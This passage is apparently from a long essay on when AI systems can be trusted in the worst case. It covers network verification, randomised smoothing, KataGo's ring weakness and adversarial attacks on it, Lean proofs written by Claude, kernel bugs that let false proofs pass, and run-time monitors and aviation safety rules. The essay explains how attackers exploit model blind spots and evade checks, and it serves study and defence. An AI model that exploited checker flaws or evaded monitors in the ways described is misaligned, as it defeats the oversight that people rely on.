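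Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. One set of problems used classifiers trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained for colour changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5 percent of the photographs correctly and had a proof of robustness for 66.0 percent. For another network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent, so the wider worst-case guarantee came with much lower average-case performance.

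Some of the verifiers' answers were wrong. For the fourth-place tool, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. They counted one for the winner and none for the runner-up, Vibecheck. Vibecheck's developers produced it in two months using an AI coding system. To catch such errors, the contest includes networks built from 3-SAT lists with known answers, and others with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find.

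### Randomised smoothing

Another approach gives up on proving things about the original network and changes how people use it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times, classify every noisy copy and take the most common label. If $f$ is the original classifier and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed classifier is

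$$g(x)=\arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big)$$

A small change to $x$ barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't alter the vote much either. If the winning label has probability at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, then $g$ gives the same label for every input within a distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.977$, for instance, $R$ is 0.5. The argument treats $f$ as a black box, so the size of the network doesn't matter. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels within a distance of 0.5 for 49 percent of test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and knew of no other method that worked at that scale.

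The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1. A total distance of 0.5 allows an attacker to change one of them by half its range, or all of them by about a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), Gaussian noise certifies only these round regions, though researchers have tried other kinds of noise to cover other shapes.

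The guarantee is also probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, because the user has to estimate $p$ from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the $3/n$ rule for failure-free tests puts $p$ at 0.997 or more with 95 percent confidence, and $R$ is about $2.7\sigma$. If a million copies all get the same label, $R$ rises only to about $4.5\sigma$.

A certificate proves that the label stays constant near one input, but the label may still be wrong. People usually want a constant label for photographs, but often not for Go positions, because a single stone can decide whether a ring of stones lives or dies and so change the correct evaluation.

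### What would a proof about KataGo have to state?

KataGo's networks of 2023 and 2024 had about 26 million parameters, fewer than the largest network in the competition, so size alone does not rule out a proof. But a proof would also have to cover the program's search, which runs the network thousands of times per move. A more basic difficulty is choosing which property to prove.

The obvious property to prove is that KataGo never turns a winning position into a losing one. Under rules that exclude draws, one of the two players has a winning position at any point in the game. If the property were proved, anyone could find out which player that is by letting KataGo play both sides from there, because that player would always win. The proof would therefore amount to a solution of Go.

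Researchers could try to prove less ambitious properties for every input, such as the consistency rules used to test chess engines, but an engine can satisfy all of these rules and still play badly. Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing to KataGo's code. The rule holds in every position, yet it gave attackers a new way to win.

For AlphaFold, the difficulty is instead that "predicts the right structure" has no formal statement, because the right structure is a fact about nature that laboratories have to measure. Some requirements can be stated formally, such as that atoms must not overlap or that rotating the coordinates should not change the shape, but the false helix in AlphaFold's prediction for guanylate-binding protein 2 could satisfy both. A more ambitious proof would show that the prediction has the lowest energy under some set of physical equations, but its conclusion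 about the real protein would be only as accurate as those equations.

ACAS Xu avoided most of this trouble because it has only five continuous inputs and its developers already had a table of advice to compare the networks with.

### Checking each answer instead of the system

For some tasks, nobody needs to prove anything about the network because its answers can be checked. If a checker accepts only correct answers and people use only the answers it accepts, they never rely on a wrong answer, however unreliable the system is, but they may get no answer at all.

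Mathematics is the clearest example. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small core program called the kernel checks each logical step. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had first proved in the 1990s. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of copies of Claude worked for 11 days and produced 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic adds in a longer account that people wrote only one line of the Lean, the statement of the theorem.

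The copies of Claude often made mistakes, and in early attempts they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. These failures don't affect the result, because the kernel checked the finished proof.

In October the company Axiom Math completed a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems and many minor ones in the published arguments. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used an alternative route to that theorem in *The Classification of Finite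 Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) observes that no one person can read proofs of this length from end to end. Trust in them depends on the statement of the theorem, the axioms and the checker, which together are much smaller than the proof.

### What the checker leaves to trust

Each of these can fail. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports a formal statement that did not match the published result it was meant to express. It also reports a published claim that was translated correctly but was false. The paper concludes that the formal proof complements its own analysis but does not replace it. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement is one short line, and a separate program confirmed that it matches the version in Lean's main public library.

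Lean's kernel had a serious bug in 2026. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In July Ramana Kumar, with help from AI, published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. The disproof passed Lean's checks only because of the bug. The developers issued a fix an hour after receiving a report of the cause. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted. A second, independent checker did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both.

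Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a way to "prove" anything in Lean, including Fermat's Last Theorem, without exploiting a flaw in the kernel. The security company found a text-handling function for which Lean's logical definition and its compiled code gave different results, and any statement can be derived from that contradiction. The trick works only if the proof relies on compiled code, which adds an extra entry to Lean's list of the axioms used. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms.

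Software around a verified part can also fail. kirancodes.me (2026) reports that automated testing of a formally verified zip program found a flaw in its archive reader and another in the supporting code that Lean programs run on.

A system that searches for anything the checker will accept may find any weakness the checker has. But a proof checker's kernel is small, has an exact specification, and can have independent implementations, so repairs are much more likely to last than they were in KataGo.

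### Which tasks allow it

Output checking requires a precise definition of a correct answer and a check that takes much less work than finding the answer. Few tasks fully meet both conditions.

| Task | Available check | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Check every step | The stated theorem follows from the axioms |
| Finding an input that breaks a network | Run the network on it | The property is false |
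| Announcing a short forced checkmate | Try every legal reply | The move wins |
| Choosing a move in an open Go position | No complete check is practical | – |
| Predicting a protein's structure | Compare it with laboratory data | The structure fits the measurements |

A full check of a winning plan in Go must include an answer to every possible reply. If the opponent has 200 legal moves on each of ten turns, there are about $10^{23}$ lines of play to check. A program can still check the outcome of a local fight exactly, such as whether a particular group can escape in the next few moves.

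For proteins, the check is an experiment, and doing without one is the main attraction of AlphaFold.

In the verification competition, a tool that reports a property as false must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network, but a tool that reports a property as proved supplies no comparable evidence. Ladner and colleagues hope to require checkable proofs in the long term.

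### Why KataGo might misjudge rings

When nobody can state the right property or check the answers, another option is to find out how the network works. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has proposed an explanation for why it misjudges rings of stones. His explanation concerns liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones.

Since each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, Wu suggests that the network counts liberties by passing running totals along the group: a stone adds its own liberties to the total arriving from one side and sends the sum on to the other. In an idealised version, the message from stone $i$ to stone $j$ at layer $t+1$ is

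$$m_{i\to j}^{(t+1)}=\ell_i+\sum_{k\ne j} m_{k\to i}^{(t)}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties beside stone $i$, and the sum runs over the other stones connected to it. On a line or a branching shape, the messages start from the tips, and every stone eventually receives the correct total. A ring has no tips, so the messages keep going round and count the same liberties again. Take a ring of 12 stones with only three liberties left. After 36 layers each message has made three laps and reports nine liberties, so a group close to capture looks safe.

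Programmers make the same mistake when they write a graph traversal that doesn't mark the nodes it has visited, so it works on trees but fails on graphs with loops. Counting correctly requires extra memory, and training puts little pressure on the network to develop it because large endangered rings hardly ever occur in ordinary games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and can be processed within a few layers.

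Wu's best evidence comes from edited positions. If he breaks the ring but keeps the inner group surrounded, the error disappears. The error doesn't seem to depend on whether the ring's liberties lie inside or outside. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo badly misjudge such positions too.

This evidence is stronger for the claim that rings cause the error than for the particular counting method. A network that misjudged rings for some other reason could give the same results. The essay on superhuman Go programs expresses doubt that the theory is complete, because KataGo solves simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this contrast is evidence that the ring matters. He was more than 70 percent confident that his account was right in outline, but had no direct confirmation.

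The vision transformer also lost to rings, which is evidence against convolutions being the only cause of the weakness. The result fits better with the other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are rare in training and the wrong method is simpler to learn. Before the experiment, Wu had said the result could go either way.

### Looking inside the networks

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in KataGo's activations, the numbers its neurons produce. They compared pairs of nearly identical boards. In each pair, one board had a complete ring and the other had a broken or incomplete ring. They built one simple pair themselves and took the others from games against KataGo. They examined the main convolutional layers one by one and found activation differences at layer 26, nearly two thirds of the way through the network.

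This narrows where to look, but two different boards must produce different activations somewhere. A stronger test would be to copy the layer's activations from the broken-ring board into the network while it evaluates the complete ring. If the evaluation changed to match that of the broken-ring board, the layer would carry the information behind the mistake. Researchers would still have to work out what the layer computes.

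In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used this copying method on Leela Chess Zero's network, without its search. The network is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so they could replace the activations of one square at a time. Activations on squares involved in later moves of the best line were unusually important for the network's choice of its first move. They also trained a probe, a small model that reads the network's activations, and it predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

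The network therefore seems to do some look-ahead of its own. But the researchers chose positions in which Leela rated one line clearly best, so the 92 percent applies only to such positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, found signs that the network looks up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines at once, though how much it looked ahead varied greatly with the position. An explanation that holds for most positions has the same limitation as a high average score, because the network's failures may occur in the remaining positions.

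### Proofs built on explanations

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to close this gap in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers and proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. If an input is four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) runs, and each extra number multiplies the number of runs by 64. A shorter proof has to use facts about how the network works, for example that it pays more attention to larger numbers. If the explanation is wrong or leaves something out, the proven limit gets worse, so the limit also measures the quality of the explanation.

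They tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter limits. The main obstacle was the part of the network's behaviour that looked like noise. When there is no pattern to use, a short proof has to assume that all the small errors add up in the worst possible way, much as interval arithmetic assumed that both neurons could reach their maximum at once.

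These proofs bound the average over all inputs. A worst-case guarantee would need a bound tight enough to rule out failure on even one input. Success at picking the largest number is exactly defined, which is another way the task is easier than Go or predicting protein structure.

### Explanations and predictions

An explanation would be much more useful if it predicted failures before an attacker found them. With the cyclic attack, search found the weakness first and Wu explained it afterwards. Testing by hand revealed the same error in another program, MiniGo, but anyone who knew the attack could have tried that without a theory about liberties.

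A reader's comment in the same online discussion came closer. It imagined a network that could not recognise rings in general and so learned to avoid them only in one corner of the board. The attacker would then build rings in another corner, and the cycle would repeat. KataGo's later history was similar. Tseng and colleagues found that after KataGo was retrained, new attackers mostly moved or reshaped the ring. The comment predicted this pattern, but not which ring would work next. It also attributed the weakness to convolutions, an explanation that the transformer result makes less likely.

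Handwritten code offers better examples. Stockfish's search relies on the assumption that some move is always better than passing. Chess programmers knew this must fail in zugzwang, and they could limit the resulting errors without waiting for lost games because the assumption was written in the code. Researchers would have to recover an equivalent assumption from KataGo's weights.

### Does worst-case trust require understanding?

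Understanding how a network works is useful because an explanation can cover inputs nobody has tried, unlike a test or a failed search for attacks. If Wu is right, one idea accounts for rings of every size and shape, whereas adversarial training had to deal with them a few at a time. Understanding may also suggest a property worth proving, such as a correct liberty count for every connected group.

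People already have worst-case guarantees without understanding how the systems work. The proofs about ACAS Xu do not explain how its networks choose an advisory. Katz and colleagues argued for automatic verification because people cannot make sense of large networks by hand. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is trustworthy whether or not anyone understands how Claude found it. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Explanations can also mislead, since people may stop looking for exceptions to a plausible account that fits nearly every case.

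These examples refute the claim in its general form. A worst-case guarantee requires an argument that covers every input, and a computer can sometimes supply one by brute force. The claim is more convincing for systems like KataGo and AlphaFold, where nobody can state the full property in a form that a verifier could prove, or easily check every answer. An explanation of how such a system works might provide an argument that covers every input, but it would have to account for rare cases as well as common ones, and no published explanation of either system comes close to doing so.

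## How safety engineering decides when a system may be trusted

Regulators license airliners even though nobody can prove that one will be safe on every flight, or test it for long enough to confirm the failure rates they require. They set limits on how often things may fail, add design rules that apply whatever the calculated rates are, and make the manufacturer write down its argument that the aircraft is safe.

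### Failure-rate targets

The more harm a failure could do, the rarer it has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how manufacturers can satisfy the US rules for large airplanes, gives these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About $10^{-5}$ |
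| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually the loss of the airplane | About $10^{-9}$ |

The one-in-a-billion limit goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That left one per ten million hours for all such faults. The authority later assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided this rough budget equally among them, which gave each $10^{-7}/100 = 10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The FAA warns that a calculated rate of $10^{-9}$ does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

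These are average-case limits. The FAA divides the number of failures expected over the lives of all airplanes of a type by their total flight hours. But it wants a system to meet the limit during the time when a failure would matter. Suppose a system matters only in the last six minutes of a ten-hour flight and fails during those minutes at a rate of $10^{-7}$ an hour. Averaged over the whole flight, the rate is only $10^{-9}$ an hour, but the FAA would compare the $10^{-7}$ rate with the limit.

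Outside aviation, the international standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels for electronic safety systems in factories, chemical plants and similar places. For a system that works continuously, level 1 allows between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures an hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$. An emergency shutdown system may sit idle for years, so the standard instead limits the chance that it fails when needed, to below one in ten at level 1 and below one in ten thousand at level 4.

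### Arguing for rates that nobody can measure

Testing cannot demonstrate a rate of $10^{-9}$ an hour, but 100,000 hours without a failure would support a rate of about $3\times10^{-5}$ for a single flight computer. If an aircraft carries two such computers and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

$$(3\times10^{-5})^2 \approx 10^{-9}$$

Redundancy thus lets engineers test each computer's failure rate separately when the joint rate is too low to establish by testing. But calculating the joint rate from the separate rates requires assuming that the computers fail independently, and a small error in that assumption can put the true rate far above the limit. If one failure in a hundred hits both computers at once, perhaps because they share a power supply, the joint rate is $3\times10^{-7}$, 300 times the limit.

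The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. The FAA allows some exceptions, such as a failure so implausible that any experienced engineer would rule it out, though manufacturers may not use probabilities to make that case. It may also allow a failure that is catastrophic only in extremely rare weather or other operating conditions.

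Engineers look for dangerous failures by listing everything the aircraft has to do and asking what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. They then use a fault tree to work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and another analysis to work forwards from the failure of each part to its effects. They also look for events that could make several backups fail together, such as a burst tyre, a fluid leak or a mistake in a shared specification.

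All these probabilities concern parts that break. The FAA calls a design mistake an "error", which may cause a failure but is not one itself. Testers can find the errors in a simple system by trying everything it does. That is impossible for complex systems, so the FAA accepts development assurance instead. The manufacturer writes down every requirement, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them, with more rigour where a mistake could do more harm. This process gives confidence in the software but does not produce a failure rate for it.

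KataGo's misjudgement of rings would count as an error in this sense. It was in the network from the end of training, and it recurs whenever someone builds the right kind of ring. Data on how often computer parts wear out could not reveal it.

Operating limits simplify the safety argument, because an aircraft manufacturer only has to cover the speeds, altitudes and weather for which the aircraft is approved. Independent reviewers then check the argument. In aviation, the regulator decides whether the manufacturer has shown compliance. IEC 61508 requires assessors to be more independent at higher safety integrity levels, and at level 4 they must come from a separate organisation.

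This calculation mostly leaves out deliberate attacks. The FAA's definition of external events includes lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires but excludes sabotage, which separate security standards cover. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to failures caused by weather, wear and chance, but not to those caused by someone looking for the aircraft's weakest point.

### Programs that fail together

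N-version programming is meant to protect against design errors through redundancy. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. This works well if the versions fail independently.

In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Without discussing their work with each other, students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

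Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a line. Programs from different universities also shared faults, so a shared teacher does not explain the result.

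A simple model shows how independently written programs can fail together. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of competent programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. Two programs chosen at random then fail together with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Assuming that programs fail independently gives only the first term. The second term is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in a thousand is hard, half of all programs get it wrong, and none fail on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 2,000 on average. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, a majority vote of three programs fails just as often.

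The experiment was less discouraging than that example. The published counts work out to an average of 702 failures per program in the million cases and about 13 joint failures per pair, so adding a second program removed 98 percent of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, an average pair would have had 0.4 joint failures, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated joint failures by a factor of about 36. A system that compares two programs might have missed fewer than 13 failures, because each case had 241 outputs and two failing programs could have got different ones wrong.

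Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result applied to one small application and did not make N-version programming useless. The technique's supporters still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that program versions fail independently at the very low failure rates aviation needs.

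Like the 27 student programs, separately trained Go programs can share a weakness. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo came from different developers, but all three learned by self-play with convolutional networks, and all three misjudge rings. For a large endangered ring, $\theta$ may be close to 1, in which case a vote among the three would also fail. The trained attacker won only a few percent of its games against the two programs it had not trained on, so a vote might have stopped that particular attacker. A vote would help less against a person who understands the ring, or against an attacker trained on the voting system itself.

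The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many programs from one specification. Versions written by the same model may well share the same mistakes, so anyone relying on them would need to repeat Knight and Leveson's test.

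### A simple controller in reserve

Running two programs is more useful when the system can respond safely if they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew followed a backup procedure. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

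Run-time assurance develops this idea for a controller too complex to verify, such as a neural network. A simple, verified backup controller waits in reserve while a monitor watches the system. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. When the complex controller proposes a command $u$ in state $x$, the monitor works out every state the system could reach before the next check, after a time $\Delta$, and allows the command only if

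$$\mathrm{Reach}(x,u,\Delta) \subseteq R$$

A monitor must switch control from the network to a backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose a train approaches the end of a track at 20 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs $20^2/2 = 200$ metres to stop. If the monitor checks once a second, the network might accelerate to 20.5 metres a second before the next check and use up about 20 metres of track. Stopping from that speed takes 210 metres, so the monitor must apply the brakes if less than about 230 metres remain.

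This is a worst-case guarantee that requires no knowledge of the network. The network could output the most dangerous command at every step and the train would still stop in time, as long as the brakes work, the sensors are accurate and nothing else appears on the track. A bad network would only slow the journey, because the monitor would keep interrupting it.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) use a related design for aircraft collision avoidance. Katz and colleagues had proved selected properties of such networks, whereas this design corrects every known mistake. The researchers trained networks to reproduce the advice in two large tables, ran them on every entry, and stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong. In use, a small program checks for a stored correction first and runs the network only if there is none.

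The two tables come from simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X and have about 2 million and 36 million entries. In the best designs, the networks got at least 97 percent of entries right, and adding the corrections made the combined system match every entry. One system shrank by a factor of almost 1,000, which matters because flight computers have little memory. A network with lower average-case accuracy would have needed a longer list of corrections, which would have made the system larger but no less safe in the worst case.

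The guarantee covers only the points listed in the table, although an earlier version of the method verified whole regions for part of the input space. It also assumes that the table's advice is good. Above all, the method needs the right answer to every input in advance, and nobody has such a table for Go or protein structure.

A chess or Go program also lacks the safe region and the fallback that run-time assurance needs. The safe region would be the set of positions that the program can still win, and nobody can recognise all of those. The fallback would be a simple player that never throws away a win, and building one would amount to solving the game. The program also cannot stop and wait, as a train can, and in Go, passing gives the opponent a free move.

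There are small exceptions near the end of a game. A chess program with at most seven pieces left on the board can consult a tablebase, which supplies both the boundary and the fallback. In Go, a player whose uncapturable stones already cover enough of the board to win can pass until the game ends, but by then it is already decided whether any large ring of stones will be captured.

AlphaFold's users have a fallback, since they can measure the structure in a laboratory. But they lack a reliable monitor for deciding when to use it, because the confidence score is sometimes high even when the prediction is wrong.

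### A small safety case

Engineers collect such arguments in a safety case, also called an assurance case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) defines it as a set of claims about a system, justified by an argument based on evidence. The paper recommends that each step of the argument be deductive, so that a claim must be true if the statements supporting it are true. Reviewers can then focus their doubts on those statements.

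The following example is for a laboratory that uses AlphaFold's predictions as starting models in X-ray crystallography.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A wrong prediction will not lead the laboratory to publish a structure with the wrong overall fold. |
| Threat model | Nobody is trying to cause an error. The inputs are natural proteins, some of them unusual. |
| Operating limits | The laboratory uses only proteins for which it has detailed X-ray data, and removes low-confidence parts of each prediction. |
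| Argument | A model with the wrong fold fits the X-ray data badly, and the laboratory rejects every model that fits badly. |
| Evidence | Badly wrong starting models usually fail to produce a readable map. The laboratory also tests each finished model on measurements that it held back while building the model. |
| Remaining doubt | The first map depends partly on the prediction and may look too much like it. Smaller errors, such as a misplaced side chain, may survive. |

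If both halves of the argument are true, the claim follows. The laboratory can enforce the second half with a written rule, so most of the doubt concerns the first. If a reviewer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that some wrong folds fit the data well, the argument cannot give more than 99 percent confidence in the claim.

The safety case depends on the data that catch AlphaFold's failures, so that a failed attempt does not lead to a wrong structure being published. AlphaFold's predictions worked for 97 percent of a difficult set of proteins, and the laboratory can use that figure to estimate how much time it will save, but the figure is not part of the safety case.

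Changing how a system is used can invalidate the case for trusting it. A chemist who designs a drug from the same prediction without X-ray data would need a new argument, perhaps one based on an early laboratory test of the first few compounds.

### What aviation regulators ask of learned components

Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, has gone furthest towards rules for machine learning in aircraft, but its rules are still drafts. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks applicants to state what the system is for, where it may operate and what it should not do. They must also show that their training data are representative, test the system in normal, abnormal and unusual conditions, and, once it is in service, watch for misuse, cyber threats and changes in the data.

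A system needs more than good test scores to be trusted. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA's earlier guidance requires numerical limits on how much worse a model may do on new data, and evidence that it behaves stably throughout its operating domain, including edge cases. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) adds that applicants must show that the domain has no safety gaps. EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each.

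Dividing the range of each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs into ten intervals gives 100,000 boxes to check. With 20 inputs, there would be $10^{20}$. The requirement is therefore realistic for a small controller but, in this form, infeasible for a system that takes a Go board or a protein sequence as input.

EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal was due to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation in 2026. The first covers systems that assist people or work under their supervision. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone website's summary of the draft, lists these exclusions:

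- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that keep learning during use
- systems that combine machine learning with other AI methods and have a high impact on safety
- AI tools that verify other systems without an independent human check

It also describes the draft as focused on supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning left for later. KataGo's self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, so a flight controller trained in a similar way would be outside the first proposal. In June 2026, EASA released a further draft of its technical guidance that addresses reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). Comments on it closed in August.

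Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown some learned components, such as one that reads runway signs, to be compatible with ordinary aviation standards up to DAL C, the level for failures with major effects. Aviation needs new methods for the more severe categories, hazardous and catastrophic failures. A joint European and American committee is writing a standard for machine learning, which was still a draft in October 2026 with publication planned for 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

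A tool may need no approval of its own from EASA if its users verify every result fully and independently. For the same reason, a computer-checked proof can be trusted even if an unreliable model wrote it.

The EU's AI Act, which applies across industries, also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and explicitly includes protection against inputs designed to make a model fail. It does not define how much effort a successful attack must take for a system to count as robust enough.

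### Is worst-case trust too much to ask?

None of these rules requires a system that can never fail, and there are good reasons not to demand one everywhere.

Regulators rely on fallible people without measuring their worst case. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a pilot's mistake. A manufacturer may assume that pilots will respond correctly to a warning if it is easy to recognise and the response does not overload the crew. If a machine makes fewer and milder mistakes than the person it replaces, it would be strange to reject it because someone can construct a case where it fails.

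This argument holds if the comparison includes the rare and difficult cases and if the machine's mistakes are no easier to repeat than a person's. The second condition often fails. A trick that fools one customs inspector in a hundred will fool about ten in a thousand, and those ten may learn from it. If the trick fools an inspection program, it fools every copy until someone repairs the program. KataGo is far better than any amateur at ordinary Go, but no amateur would lose to the same beginner's trick hundreds of times in a row.

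Many uses have no adversary. A student who reviews games with KataGo and a biologist who looks up an AlphaFold prediction are both unlikely to meet the worst possible input. Good average performance is the right evidence for trusting the system in such cases, as long as the users' inputs resemble the tested ones and they can tolerate a rare mistake. A biologist who studies proteins with two folds has less reason to rely on the average than the student does, because AlphaFold has difficulty with that whole class of protein.

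A search can also act as an adversary without anyone intending it, as when a protein designer's search picks out sequences that the predictor scores too highly. A Go program is harmless when used for teaching, but people have a reason to attack it once they can win money by beating it.

The last reason is that people can often catch errors before they do harm. If a system fails with probability $p$ and a check catches a share $c$ of the failures, the rate of uncaught failures is

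$$p(1-c)$$

If a system fails in 1 percent of cases and a check catches 95 percent of those failures, one case in 2,000 is an uncaught failure. The check has to come early enough to prevent the harm, and the fraction it catches, $c$, has to be measured on the system's actual failures. A second program used as the check may catch few of them if it has the same weaknesses as the system. A human reviewer may do little better, since EASA warns that people can over-trust a system and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Against an attacker, $c$ can fall to zero, because the attacker can look for failures that the check misses.
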